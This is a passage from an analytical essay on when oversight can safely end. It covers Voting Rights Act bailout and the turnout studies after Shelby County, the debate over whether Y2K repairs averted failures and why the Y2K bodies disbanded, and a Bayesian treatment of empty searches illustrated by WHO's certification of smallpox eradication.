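The law allowed for such differences through a procedure called bailout, in which a single county or town could ask the federal court in Washington to release it from preclearance. This gave the law an exit criterion, which is a result, stated in advance, that ends a mandate or one of its powers.

The Department of Justice's *Section 4 Of The Voting Rights Act* sets out the conditions for release that Congress rewrote in 1982, effective August 1984. An applicant had to show that, over the previous ten years, it had submitted every voting change for approval, received no objections and lost no lawsuits over voting discrimination. It also had to show constructive efforts to widen access to registration and voting. A county had to prove all this for every town and school district inside it. For ten years after the release, the court could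 reopen the case and restore preclearance if the applicant returned to discriminatory voting practices.

Bailout partly answers Roberts, because a clean record ended oversight for an individual county. The defenders of preclearance had also said beforehand what record would satisfy them, as Popper would have wanted. However, ending the whole system had no such test and depended on a vote in Congress.

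The test also had the weakness that Roberts pointed out, since a county that behaved well only because the Justice Department was watching could pass it. The court's ten further years of supervision helped, because people could see how the county behaved when it no longer needed permission, and the court could reverse a mistake.

For years hardly anyone used the new procedure. The department's list has no releases between August 1984 and October 1997, when the city of Fairfax, Virginia, won one. The next 17 were also in Virginia. In June 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that any local government under preclearance, however small, could apply, and 24 more releases followed by May 2013. Ginsburg put the total at nearly 200 jurisdictions, but one judgment could cover many. The judgment for Merced County, California, also covered about 84 other local bodies. No whole state appears on the department's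 list, nor does any place in Mississippi, Louisiana or South Carolina.

The small number of releases could mean that most places did not deserve one, that applying was too much trouble, or that the department resisted releasing them. Von Spakovsky (2011), in *The Bailout Bait and Switch*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, accused the department of opposing bailouts for decades and then giving in only to save Section 5 in court. Ginsburg wrote that the department had agreed to every application from an eligible jurisdiction since 1984. Both accounts could be true if the department took a strict view of who was eligible.

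Shelby County did not qualify for release from federal oversight. In 2008 Calera, a city in the county, asked the Justice Department to approve a map that eliminated the city's only majority-Black district. The department objected, but the city held the election under the new map anyway, and the Black councilman who represented the district lost his seat. The department had to sue to get the district back.

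### After the ruling

The ruling ended preclearance on the same day in every place that was subject to it. Most of the country had never been subject to it, so researchers could compare what happened in the two groups.

Some states acted at once. Within 24 hours, the Texas attorney general announced that the state would start enforcing a voter identification law that had been on hold under federal review. Komisarchik and White measured the wider pattern using difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in unaffected places from the change in affected ones to cancel out national trends. They found that the share of states with photo identification laws rose 44 percentage points more among formerly covered states than among the others.

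This is good evidence that preclearance had been holding some laws back, but it does not show that officials passed them to discriminate. Some states outside the formula adopted such laws too, and the Justice Department had approved Georgia's while preclearance was still in force.

Deterrence is harder to detect. Komisarchik and White found that the share of voters removed from the rolls was 2.3 points higher in counties released from preclearance than in other counties, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. They also describe two experiments on how local election officials answered voters' questions. In 2012, White and colleagues found ethnic discrimination in the answers across the country but not in places under preclearance. When Hughes and colleagues ran a similar experiment after the ruling, the formerly covered places no longer differed from the others. The Justice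 Department had never reviewed how officials answered voters, so the first result suggests that federal attention improved behavior more generally, and the second suggests that this effect faded.

Studies of turnout disagree more. Morris, Miller and Grange (2021), in *Racial Turnout Gap Grew in Jurisdictions Previously Covered by the Voting Rights*, reported that the white-Black turnout gap grew by between 9.2 and 20.9 points from 2012 to 2020 in the six states originally under preclearance. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, and 2012 is an unusual starting point because Black turnout that year was higher than white turnout in five of the six states, according to the census figures Roberts cited.

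Komisarchik and White compared about 900 formerly covered counties with more than 2,000 others, using voter records from 2008 to 2020. The gap in turnout between Black and white citizens widened by 0.7 points more in the formerly covered counties, and the gap in registration by 0.4 points. Neither figure was distinguishable from zero. The plausible range for the turnout figure is from a widening of about 2.3 points to a narrowing of about 0.9, so the study is good evidence against a large average effect but not against a small one.

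Billings, Braun and colleagues found a small effect in a 2023 preprint, *Disparate Racial Impacts of Shelby County v. Holder on Voter Turnout*. They used census blocks, the smallest areas for which the census publishes figures, and compared turnout in blocks where more than 11 percent of residents were Black with turnout in blocks that had no Black residents. They then compared how this difference changed after 2013 in counties that had been under federal oversight and in those that had not. Relative turnout in the blocks with more Black residents fell by about one point. The effect grew with each election up to 2018 and was larger in counties with more Black and Hispanic residents. But the data came from a single copy of the voter rolls made in 2020, which left out anyone officials had already removed, so the researchers could measure turnout only among people who were still registered.

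The largest estimate with a comparison group comes from the Brennan Center, a policy institute that campaigns for voting rights. It concluded that by 2022 the white-Black turnout gap in formerly covered areas was about five percentage points wider than it would have been with the Voting Rights Act in full force. In a fact sheet, the center also reports that the gap between white and nonwhite voters grew by nine points in these areas and by five in demographically similar ones.

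In more recent work, Morris and Miller also find that ending preclearance widened the gap. Komisarchik and White examined an earlier version of that paper and traced most of the disagreement to whether counties were weighted equally or by population.

This can make a large difference. If the gap widens by five points in nine counties with 1,000 Black citizens each, and does not change in one county with 91,000, the average change is 4.5 points across counties but only 0.45 points across people. Morris and Miller found smaller effects in large urban counties such as Harris County, Texas, a pattern that would make the two averages differ in this way.

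Komisarchik and White prefer to weight by population, which is the right choice for estimating how the ruling affected a typical Black voter. They also note that estimates of voters' race are least reliable where few Black voters live. But an average across people can hide serious harm in small counties, and the Kilmichael case shows that preclearance could have mattered most in small places. Weighting also may not fully explain why the results differ. Morris and Miller's data run to 2022, while Komisarchik and White's end in 2020, an election they hesitate to interpret because of the pandemic. If the effect grows over time, as it did in Billings and colleagues' data, studies that end earlier will find a smaller effect.

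### What the ending of preclearance revealed

Ending preclearance made it possible to test the claim about deterrence, but it also exposed voters to any harm preclearance had been preventing. The rapid spread of photo identification laws supports Ginsburg's view that states' behavior under oversight was a poor guide to what they would do without it.

The turnout studies support Roberts's view that conditions had changed greatly since 1965. Even the Brennan Center's five-point estimate is small compared with Mississippi's 63-point registration gap in 1965. But the studies measure the effect of ending preclearance while other protections stayed in place, so the comparison with 1965 makes the decision look better than it should. Literacy tests were still illegal, and voters could still sue under Section 2. In 2016 they persuaded an appeals court to strike down a North Carolina law that had targeted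 Black voters "with almost surgical precision," though the case took three years.

Turnout also depends on how people react to new obstacles. Even if new rules made voting harder, turnout could stay the same if angry voters made a greater effort to vote. Komisarchik and White looked for signs of such a reaction and found only weak ones.

A larger problem is that much of Ginsburg's evidence was not about turnout. She was especially concerned with changes that let Black citizens vote but made their votes count for less, such as Calera's map. Komisarchik and White found no clear change in the number of Black members of Congress from formerly covered areas, and they cite work by Stephanopoulos and colleagues showing that new district maps there did not reduce minority representation. But Billings and colleagues quote a civil rights group as saying that over 85 percent of preclearance work was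 local. A study of turnout or Congress would miss most cases like Calera, where a city redrew its map and one councilman lost his seat.

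## Whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster, and why the Y2K bodies closed

The year-2000 computer fault, known as Y2K or the millennium bug, was tied to a single date, January 1, 2000, whereas preclearance guarded against something that local officials could try in any year. Governments and companies around the world repaired or replaced their computer systems beforehand. Most estimates put the cost between $200 billion and $500 billion. Only minor problems occurred on the day, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs were the reason.

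Many programs stored a year as two digits, so they would read 00 as 1900 instead of 2000. Programmers adopted this format in the 1960s, when storage was expensive and they did not expect their programs to last until the end of the century. These programs could go wrong whenever they sorted dates, checked whether something had expired or counted the days between two events. Some went wrong years before 2000. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes an insurer that sent out renewals running from 1996 to 1900, and a 104-year-old American who was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because she had been born in "88."

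Software errors were not new, but this one could affect many systems at the same moment. Programmers could fix it by expanding every year to four digits or by using a cheaper method called windowing, which keeps the two digits and has the program read, say, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019. A windowed program misreads years again once they pass the end of the window.

### Setting the clocks forward

The scarcity of computer failures in January 2000 could show only how computers behaved after the repairs. Engineers could test what an unrepaired system would do by setting its clock forward to 2000.

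In mid-1997 Chrysler shut down an assembly plant and turned its clocks to December 31, 1999. The security system stopped letting anyone in or out, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have calculated people's pay. The following year a Swedish nuclear utility set a reactor's computers to January 1, 2000, expecting them to run normally. The computers did not recognize the date and shut the reactor down.

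These tests are direct evidence of the risk without repairs, but they can't show how common such faults were, because people remembered the tests that found faults and not the ones that plants passed. Kraft's tests are more useful because the company counted. It checked 832 programmable controllers, the small computers that run machinery on a production line. About 10 percent of them, or 83, used dates in some way, and 4 percent of those, or about three controllers, had a fault that would have mattered in 2000. That is about 1 in 250 of all the controllers checked.

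Kraft had good reason to look for faulty controllers, since one could leave food undercooked and force the company to stop the line and destroy any food it was unsure of. But three bad controllers would not have brought down a food company. Most of Kraft's testing went into equipment that turned out to be fine, which helps explain why preparing for Y2K cost so much.

Thomas, who reports all these tests, saw more of the repair work than almost anyone, but he is not a neutral witness because he also sold it. He led Deloitte's Y2K services internationally for several years in the 1990s and later audited the repair program at Britain's air traffic control service. He concedes, however, that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, and says some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock.

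The most frightening forecasts concerned embedded chips, the processors inside machinery, elevators and power stations. Testing mostly supported the sceptics, and it gave people good evidence before the date arrived that the chips were mostly harmless. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of them to fail. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that tests in the last quarter of 1999 lowered the forecast to 0.001 percent.

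### Faults that got through

Some systems failed despite the repairs. The most serious case that Thomas describes was in Britain, where nine hospitals used a program called PathLAN to process pathology tests. It had worked perfectly for a decade, but from January 2000 it miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth, which put some of them in the wrong age-based risk group for Down syndrome. More than 150 women got wrong results, and some who should have been offered further tests were told they did not need any. The mistake was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down syndrome.

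Most failures were far less harmful. In the last days of December 1999, a type of card machine in British shops began rejecting cards because it looked four working days ahead and could not handle dates in 2000. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. At the turn of the year, a faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and harm of that kind has to be subtracted from whatever the repairs achieved.

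John Koskinen, who ran the American effort as chair of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, thought the failures that did occur indicated what would have happened without the repairs. In a January 2000 interview, included in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), he mentioned a list of about 90 problems around the world and called it "an indication where we were headed if we didn't do anything."

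The strength of that indication depends on what share of the faults the repairers had caught. If they had caught 99 percent, the 90 failures that got through would imply about 9,000 without repairs, compared with 180 if they had caught half. Nobody knew the real share, and the 90 included only reported failures.

The number of failures is also a poor guide to how bad they would have been. Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, describes a conference that same January at which Y2K managers classed 80 percent of the failures as insignificant, 16 percent as brief interruptions of service and 4 percent as significant interruptions.

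Koskinen's better argument rested on what organizations had found in their own systems. Los Angeles County had checked thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60 percent would have stopped without repairs. He also thought that the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on January 3 if everyone had stopped Y2K work two years earlier. These judgments came from people who had reason to defend their heavy spending on repairs, but who had also examined the code.

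### The places that did less

John Quiggin, an Australian economist, compared the countries and firms that had spent heavily on repairs with those that had not. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) concluded that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K had been wasted. For most systems he would have preferred "fix on failure," which means repairing something only after it breaks. He had published articles doubting the danger in 1998 and 1999, so his skepticism did not come from hindsight, though he did have a prediction to defend.

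Quiggin's main example was Italy. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. That November a British business group advised travelers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Quiggin says people in Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, and Western governments drew up plans to evacuate embassy staff. Neither Italy nor Eastern Europe had serious failures.

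Small firms did less to prepare than large ones, even in the United States. Surveys had found that many of the country's 23 million small businesses were not ready, yet few reported trouble afterwards. The President's Council explained that firms do not usually report a problem they can fix quickly. It added that over 70 percent of companies had already had Y2K glitches before the new year, almost all without the public noticing. Quiggin replied that this was "fix on failure", meaning repairing systems only after they fail, and that it had evidently worked.

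Quiggin also thought the outcome was predictable by mid-1999. Many systems work with future dates, and many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so some faults had to show up early. Gartner, a consulting firm that had done much to raise the alarm, estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur in 1999, 10 percent on January 1, 2000, and 55 percent during the rest of that year. By those figures, 2000 would bring about twice as many failures as 1999. But no critical system failures had been reported in 1999, so he took zero as the best estimate for 2000, even if nobody did any more repairs.

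Quiggin made clever use of the alarmists' own forecast, and his inference turned out to be right, but it was less secure than it looks. If an average of one critical failure had been expected in 1999, there would still have been about a 37 percent chance of seeing none, and about two would then have been expected in 2000. More importantly, many of the programs that first had to handle 2000 dates during 1999 had already been through repairs, because most companies had set themselves a deadline of December 1998. The inference is strongest for the poorly prepared organizations that entered their 2000 financial year without trouble.

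### Why the unprepared countries came through

Defenders of the repairs had several explanations for why Italy and Eastern Europe had few problems despite starting late. One was that late starters could use what others had already learned. Engineers took about a year of testing to establish that elevators were not at risk, and after that nobody else had to check. In mid-1999, American chemical manufacturers and the Environmental Protection Agency issued a brochure that listed the vulnerable systems in a chemical plant and explained how to fix them.

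The repairs also became much cheaper. In 1996, repairing a line of business code cost $1 or $2, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Automated tools instead cut the price to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored and the World Bank funded.

Umpleby learned at the conference that multinational companies had started working on the problem in Italy long before the government did. When the new Italian coordinator began asking the main utilities about their systems, they told him, "It's been fixed." The companies depended on those utilities and had helped them prepare, but apparently nobody had told the government. If this is right, the late start of Italy's official program is a poor measure of how much repair work Italy did. However, Umpleby heard the story from people who had worked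 on the repairs, and he had taken the danger seriously himself.

The defenders also argued that less computerized countries had less to lose. Many power and telephone systems in developing countries still used analog controls with no date in them. Quiggin accepted this for very poor countries but called it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He added that among countries that used computers widely, the less advanced ones should have been more vulnerable because of their old mainframes and code.

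He had two answers to the claim that latecomers had borrowed other people's fixes. First, officials had said that organizations must check huge numbers of devices one by one, and borrowed knowledge could hardly have replaced that checking. Second, if borrowing did work, Australia should have done as Italy did and saved much of the A$12 billion it reportedly spent.

The elevator example is a reasonable reply to Koskinen's first answer, because once engineers knew that a type of device was harmless, other owners of that type could skip the check. His second answer is harder to dismiss. He said that if everybody had waited until early 1999, the large banks would never have finished, which is probably true. But a country the size of Australia could have waited for others without making everyone wait. It would have risked the tools arriving too late for its own banks.

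Spending figures offer a rough test of how little Italy did. The International Y2K Cooperation Center divided each country's estimated Y2K spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, its stand-in for the number of computer systems. Thomas quotes the results as $195 per line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. Italy spent about $2.5 billion that year, so it did do something, though at about half the American rate per line.

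But these figures overstate Italy's effort relative to America's, because they leave out spending before 1999, and the United States was already working hard on repairs by then. According to the Senate committee, the research firm that supplied the estimates put total American spending at $134 billion. Divided by the same 172 million telephone lines, that comes to about $780 per line, eight times Italy's figure for 1999. Italy's total would be higher if it had spent much before that year. The comparison is also less exact because a dollar repaired far more code in 1999 than in 1996. Italy may have got a good part of the American result for far less money.

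Bulgaria, where the index was only $2, fits the sceptics' description much better. It came through about as well as Sweden, which had the highest index, $318, but it depended much less on computers. Italy was similar enough to the heavy spenders for a fair comparison, but it had done a good deal of repair work. So neither country shows what would have happened to an advanced economy that did nothing.

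Official reports are also a bad guide to how many smaller failures happened abroad. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Germany, Britain and Brazil, had reported no incidents to the international center even though reliable news services had reported some there. Many organizations had extra staff standing by or ran equipment by hand over the new year, and others set their clocks back, which postponed the problem. None of this could have hidden a national blackout, so Quiggin was right that no disaster happened in these countries.

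### How much of the money was wasted

The two sides have since conceded a good deal to each other. Koskinen said in the Office of International Information Programs interview that many smaller organizations had handled the problem "in an ad hoc way, at the end," and had come through well. Quiggin always made an exception for a few critical systems. Twenty-five years after the event, he went further in a reply to readers in *Y2K*, granting that the repairs had been a success for programmers in large organizations that relied on correct dates. He still thought the same approach had wasted a lot of other people's time and money.

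One of those readers had written laboratory software in the late 1990s and found faults that would have affected a company serving millions of patients in Queensland. Blood samples spoil and some tests are urgent, so a laboratory that waits for a failure has to repair its system while a backlog builds up. Fix on failure also requires someone to notice the failure, and PathLAN kept printing plausible but wrong results.

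Fail-safe design also has limits. Quiggin observed that engineers design critical equipment to go into its safest state when something breaks, as railroad crossing gates drop when the power fails. The Swedish reactor did this, but a shut-down reactor still needs electricity for months to cool its core. Umpleby reports that in Russia and Ukraine, where the reactors' monitoring systems had Y2K faults, shutting down many reactors at once could have left too little power for the population in midwinter. American and European organizations helped repair the essential equipment before 2000.

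The evidence therefore supports repairing large financial, medical and control systems much more strongly than checking everything else. Nobody has worked out how much money went to each. The Australian government's account of its program was a 17-page report that did not weigh costs against benefits. A National Academies study of the US Air Force's Y2K effort notes that researchers did surprisingly little analysis after January 1, 2000, because so many people had dismissed Y2K as a nonevent or a hoax. More research might have proved the defenders of the repairs right.

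### Who would have taken the blame

Quiggin attributed the overspending more to the way organizations assign blame than to a conspiracy of consultants. A manager who recommended fixing systems only when they failed would get modest credit for saving money, but would be in serious trouble if anything broke in January 2000. Recommending that everything be repaired carried almost no risk, because if nothing went wrong, the manager could say the repairs had worked. The threat of lawsuits made this imbalance worse, especially in the United States and other English-speaking countries, which were also the most eager to spend.

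Koskinen said that a company head whose systems had failed could not have excused himself by pointing to how much money he had saved.

Interviews in the National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk* show how little risk the Air Force would accept in its Y2K work. Technicians wanted to concentrate on the systems that mattered, but their superiors, according to one manager, "basically said 'Any risk at all, forget it.'" Staff had to answer questions about refrigerators and lawn sprinklers, and one unit checked whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was ready for 2000. Another manager had to spend a week recertifying a system after a minor change because he could not guarantee that it would not fail. The Air Force was one military organization with an unusual fear of predictable accidents, but its people also spoke of lawyers and of having to show "due diligence," which worried companies too.

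Quiggin's point establishes that praise from Los Angeles County's officials carries little weight by itself, though their incentive to claim credit doesn't show that the credit is undeserved. They would have praised their repairs after any quiet New Year, whether or not 60 percent of their systems had been about to stop.

### Why the bodies closed

The main Y2K bodies shut down within three months, even though the people in charge could have used the quiet as a reason to stay on. They had the incentives Quiggin described, nobody could prove them wrong, and they sincerely believed that their work had averted a crisis. The later debate was mostly about whether the money had been wasted.

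The Senate created its Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem on April 2, 1998, and authorized it only through February 29, 2000, after which it was to "permanently disband," according to the committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. It disbanded on February 29. In its final report, the committee called the threat "very real" and the spending justified, and did not ask for more time. The International Y2K Cooperation Center scheduled its closing for March 1. The President's Council closed at the end of March, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000).

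Defenders of the Y2K repairs believed that many systems would have failed without them and that the repaired systems now worked. Critics believed that few would have failed anyway. By March 2000 the date had passed, and the repairs would stay in the software even if the office that had urged people to make them closed. Both sides could therefore agree that little would happen if the Y2K bodies closed, without settling how many systems would have failed without repairs.

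There was no such agreement about homeland security. Someone who believed in 2006 that the new measures had stopped terrorist attacks would also expect attacks to resume if the measures ended, so disagreement about whether they had worked was also disagreement about whether it was safe to end them.

Because the date of the danger was known, the Senate could also set the committee's last day nearly two years ahead, before anyone had results to defend. This was in effect a sunset clause, and it fit the timing of the danger unusually well.

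### Later dates

Some danger remained after January 1, which gave anyone who wanted to keep the Y2K bodies open an argument for doing so. In mid-January one commentator, adjusting Gartner's figures, suggested that only 5 percent of the problems had emerged, and listed sixteen more critical dates in 2000. Gartner expected failures to peak in mid-2000, with some lasting into 2003. The Senate committee warned of faults that would appear when firms closed their quarterly or annual books, and of foreign systems whose owners had only set the clocks back.

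February 29 got the most attention. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 2000 was one. A programmer who knew the rule about 100 but not the exception for 400 would have left the day out. Quiggin thought it a sign of mania that anyone took this seriously, and argued that leap years had never caused date errors big enough to make the news. Thomas's teams never found a personal computer with the fault. But on December 31, 1996, an aluminum plant's control system shut down because it could not process the 366th day of the year, which damaged equipment and caused a long delay in production.

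The President's Council stayed open past the leap day, February 29, to watch for trouble, and the international center planned an informal watch. The Senate committee disbanded on the leap day. Its staff had seen the navy rehearse the date successfully, and the committee expected only "minor nuisances" for the rest of the year.

These warnings could not justify keeping a body open for long, because each was about a specific date. Once March 1 arrived, nobody could use February 29 as a reason to continue. The president's annual statement that "the terrorist threat continues" is not tied to a date. Gartner's forecast of problems until 2003 was vaguer and might have supported a longer mandate, but by the summer few people believed it. Quiggin says that several Y2K programs meant to run for years closed within months.

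One of the later dates is 2038, when the clocks in some older Unix systems will run out of room and roll over. The Senate committee mentioned this in 2000 and did not expect widespread trouble. Thomas adds that no one knows how many windowed programs are still in use and will fail at the end of their windows. Such problems can be real and still not need a special body, since ordinary maintenance may take care of them. A programmer who commented on Quiggin's later essay said he was already converting his own systems for 2038.

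### The attempt to keep the coordination center

The one serious fight over closing concerned the Information Coordination Center, a $50 million operation in Washington that collected reports of failures from government and industry over the new year. Government Executive's *Feds draw lessons for computer security from Y2K* (1999) reported that officials had already told senators in July 1999 that the center was an investment in later defenses against cyberterrorism. Robert Bennett, the Utah Republican who chaired the Senate committee, had asked whether it was wise to spend so much for such a brief period.

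By February 2000 Bennett wanted to keep the center. Route Fifty's *Security advocates find it tough to ride Y2K coattails* (2000) reports that Richard Clarke, the White House coordinator for security and counterterrorism, had proposed turning it into a base for rebuilding computer systems after a cyberattack, and that Bennett backed him. On the day Bennett disbanded his own committee, he urged President Clinton not to shut the center down. The Deseret News reported that he cited recent attacks on well-known shopping websites. Some of the center's equipment suppliers also suggested keeping it as a security facility.

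Bennett had just declared the Y2K bug dead, so he proposed a new job for the center and offered fresh evidence of a different danger. He did not cite the quiet New Year as proof that the bug still threatened anyone. That is a more honest way to ask for an extension, but it would have tied the center to a danger that, unlike Y2K, had no date.

The White House budget office refused calls to turn the Y2K center into an IT security site. Britt and Dorobek (2000) reported in *Y2K center closes; calls for IT security site go unheeded* that Sally Katzen, a senior official at the office, said the administration had intended the center for Y2K alone and had planned from the start to close it after the leap day. In May the office was dismantling the center, and most of its computers and communications equipment were to go to the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

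*Y2K center director laments what might have been* (Dorobek, 2000) reports that Peter Kind, the retired general who had directed the center, complained that the government, in closing it, had missed a "golden opportunity" to apply what it had learned to protecting critical infrastructure. Air Force officers made a similar complaint about their own service, which made little formal effort to apply its Y2K work to computer security. They may well have been right, since the Senate committee had named infrastructure protection as the next major challenge and found responsibility for it spread across 15 agencies. But because the center already had a planned end, its supporters had to persuade the government that a cybersecurity center was worth having, and they failed.

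## Certifying that a threat is gone by looking for it

Most threats have no date after which the danger is over. By the late 1970s the World Health Organization (WHO) believed it had stopped smallpox, but many governments still vaccinated against it. To persuade them to stop, WHO had to show that smallpox was no longer spreading anywhere, so it sent people to look for the virus.

A search can do better than waiting because it may find a threat that has not yet become apparent. How much better depends on its sensitivity, the probability that it finds the threat if the threat is there. Finding nothing is strong evidence that the threat has gone if sensitivity is very high, but it means little if the search would probably have missed the threat.

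### What an empty search is worth

Veterinary scientists have worked out the mathematics, since governments often need to show that their herds are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* defines the probability of freedom as the chance that a herd or country really is free, given that its surveillance found nothing. *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea*, a study of a cattle virus in Danish dairy herds, calculates it with Bayes' rule. The same rule, turned round to give the chance that the threat remains and extended to several searches, is:

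P(threat remains, after n empty searches) = p(1 − s)^n / [1 − p + p(1 − s)^n]

Here p is the probability before the searches that the threat is present, s is the sensitivity of each search, and n is the number of searches. The term (1 − s)^n is the chance that all of them miss a threat that is present. The denominator is the probability of finding nothing, either because the threat is absent or because every search missed it.

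Suppose the threat has a 50% chance of being present and each search has a sensitivity of 60%. If the threat is present, one search misses it 40% of the time, and five in a row all miss it 0.4^5 of the time, or about 1%. After five empty searches, the probability that the threat remains is 0.00512 / 0.50512, which is also about 1%.

| Empty searches | Sensitivity 10% | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 90% |
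|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 47.4% | 28.6% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 44.8% | 13.8% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 37.1% | 1.0% | under 0.01% |

Waiting to see whether a disaster happens is a very poor way to search for a threat. In the earlier example, a live threat under good protection had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, so a year of waiting had a sensitivity of 1%. Five searches with 60% sensitivity that find nothing provide as much evidence that the threat is gone as about 456 years without a disaster.

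The table also shows that Mueller and Clark Kent Ervin were in effect disagreeing about the sensitivity of the FBI's search when it found no al-Qaeda cells. If the sensitivity was 90%, finding nothing should have lowered a 50% probability that cells existed to 9%. If it was 10%, the probability should have fallen only to 47%. Mueller assumed that the search would probably have found any cells and Ervin assumed that it could easily have missed them, but neither had a measurement of its sensitivity.

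### What the formula takes for granted

The calculation applies only when every search has found nothing, and it assumes that nobody mistakes something harmless for the threat. *Combining information from surveys of several species to estimate the probability of freedom from Echinococcus multilocularis in Sweden, Finland and Norway*, a study of a tapeworm, meets the second condition by counting follow-up tests on any suspicious result as part of the search.

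The searches must also miss independently of each other, which they won't if they share a blind spot. The threat must not return between searches either, because old results lose value if it can. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance for poliovirus*, on the search for polio in Australia, finds that confidence then stops rising at some level, even if further searches find nothing. For example, if a disease has a 3% chance of coming back each year and the yearly search has a sensitivity of 60%, the probability that it is present never settles below about 2%, even just after a search finds nothing.

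Sensitivity also depends on the size of the threat a search is meant to find. The Danish researchers calculated one figure for a virus in 0.2 percent of herds and another for 0.02 percent, because fewer infected herds are harder to find. A police search that would almost certainly expose a network of fifty people might easily miss one of three, so anyone reporting that a search found nothing should say how small a threat it could have found.

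People who disagree about p can still come to agree. Someone who starts 90% sure that the threat is present should be down to about 8% after the five searches in the example, and below 1% after three more. But the probability never reaches zero. The European Union acknowledged this in its rules for scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats that is difficult to detect in live animals. A 2013 regulation replaced the category of "free" countries with countries at "negligible risk," according to *Evaluation of the application of the Czech Republic to be recognised as having a negligible risk of scrapie*.

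### How WHO certified the end of smallpox

Smallpox was unusually easy to search for. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of WHO's history of the campaign, explains that the virus had no animal host, did not lie dormant in people, and rarely infected anyone without making them visibly ill. It could survive only by continuing to spread from person to person, and many of the people it infected would have a conspicuous rash. A terrorist cell is harder to find because it can do nothing for two years and still survive.

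This is why WHO could use a time limit. In 1967 its experts decided that a country with active surveillance should go at least two years without a case before it could be certified free of smallpox. According to the history, the number was arbitrary and the experts adopted it "without much discussion," but later experience supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, officials thought they had stopped the disease and then discovered further outbreaks, all within 34 weeks. WHO's smallpox staff eventually believed that one year would be enough where the searching was good, but they kept to two.

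The two years counted because people were searching throughout them. In the last countries to eliminate smallpox, including India, Bangladesh and Somalia, teams searched house to house nationwide, finishing each round within three or four weeks. Elsewhere, teams usually aimed to reach communities containing at least a fifth of the population. Searchers showed people a picture of a smallpox patient and asked whether they had seen anyone like that.

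WHO also checked the searchers' work by having assessors revisit a random sample of the houses and villages, up to 10 percent each month. Teams that surveyed children's faces should have found some with scars from before smallpox disappeared, because the severe form left lasting scars on about 70 percent of Asian survivors. The work of a team that found none was suspect. If the youngest scarred child had fallen ill before the last known case, that was evidence that the official date for it was right. The method was useless for the milder form, which left such scars on only 7 percent of patients in a Somali study, so for that form WHO looked for chickenpox instead. A system that caught most cases of chickenpox would probably have caught smallpox too.

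In parts of India, health officers risked punishment for reporting a case, because their superiors took it as proof that they had vaccinated badly. A cash reward gave their junior staff a reason to report cases themselves. WHO could also measure how far its message had spread by having searchers ask villagers whether they knew about the reward and its amount. By 1978 WHO was offering $1,000 for a confirmed case that had spread from person to person. Reports came in from many countries, including France and the United States, but all were false alarms.

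Laboratory results also supported the conclusion that smallpox was gone. WHO's two reference laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, tested 288 samples from suspected cases and similar illnesses in 1974 and more than 4,200 in each of 1978 and 1979. No samples were positive after October 1977. More testing usually finds more cases of a disease that is still spreading, so finding none with about fifteen times as many tests was much better evidence than a fall in reported cases would have been.

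WHO did not want to judge its own success in eradicating smallpox, so it asked outside experts to inspect each country's evidence. The first attempt, in South America in 1973, went badly. Brazil insisted that its own secretary of public health chair the commission, which examined the records superficially, certified that the disease was gone, and still recommended that routine vaccination continue as before.

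Later commissions were better. WHO no longer let anyone from a country under review chair them, and it recruited experts from neighboring countries that would suffer if the disease was still there. When a commission met in Indonesia in 1974, its Australian and Malaysian members arrived doubting that smallpox had gone. WHO's staff welcomed the doubters because their agreement would carry more weight. WHO also required each commission either to say that it was satisfied or to name the specific measures that would satisfy it, so a commission could not simply answer that nobody could ever be sure.

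The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia, where the patient developed a rash on October 26, 1977. After two more years of searching, a global commission of outside scientists concluded on December 9, 1979, that the disease was gone. WHO's member countries declared it eradicated at the World Health Assembly on May 8, 1980.

The evidence was better in some places than in others. WHO required special measures in 79 countries, but 121 other countries and territories only had to sign a statement that they had been free of smallpox for two years. Western Africa had largely stopped its special surveillance by the time the commission arrived. However, local health workers had noticed Lassa fever and Ebola within months, and would probably have noticed smallpox in the six years since its last case. China had supposedly been free of the disease since about 1960, but WHO learned only in 1984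 that people practicing an old method of inoculation with live smallpox had caused outbreaks there in the mid-1960s. Those outbreaks were long over by 1979, so the certificate was still correct, but they show how much a government's own report could leave out.

### What WHO closed and what it kept

Smallpox vaccination was worth ending because the vaccine occasionally killed people. At the end of 1979, 103 countries still vaccinated routinely. *Post-Eradication Operations*, another chapter of the history, records that the number fell to 52 within a year and to two by the end of 1983. The last two, Albania and France, stopped in 1984. By 1982 no country officially required travelers to carry a smallpox vaccination certificate. The global commission dissolved on the day of the declaration.

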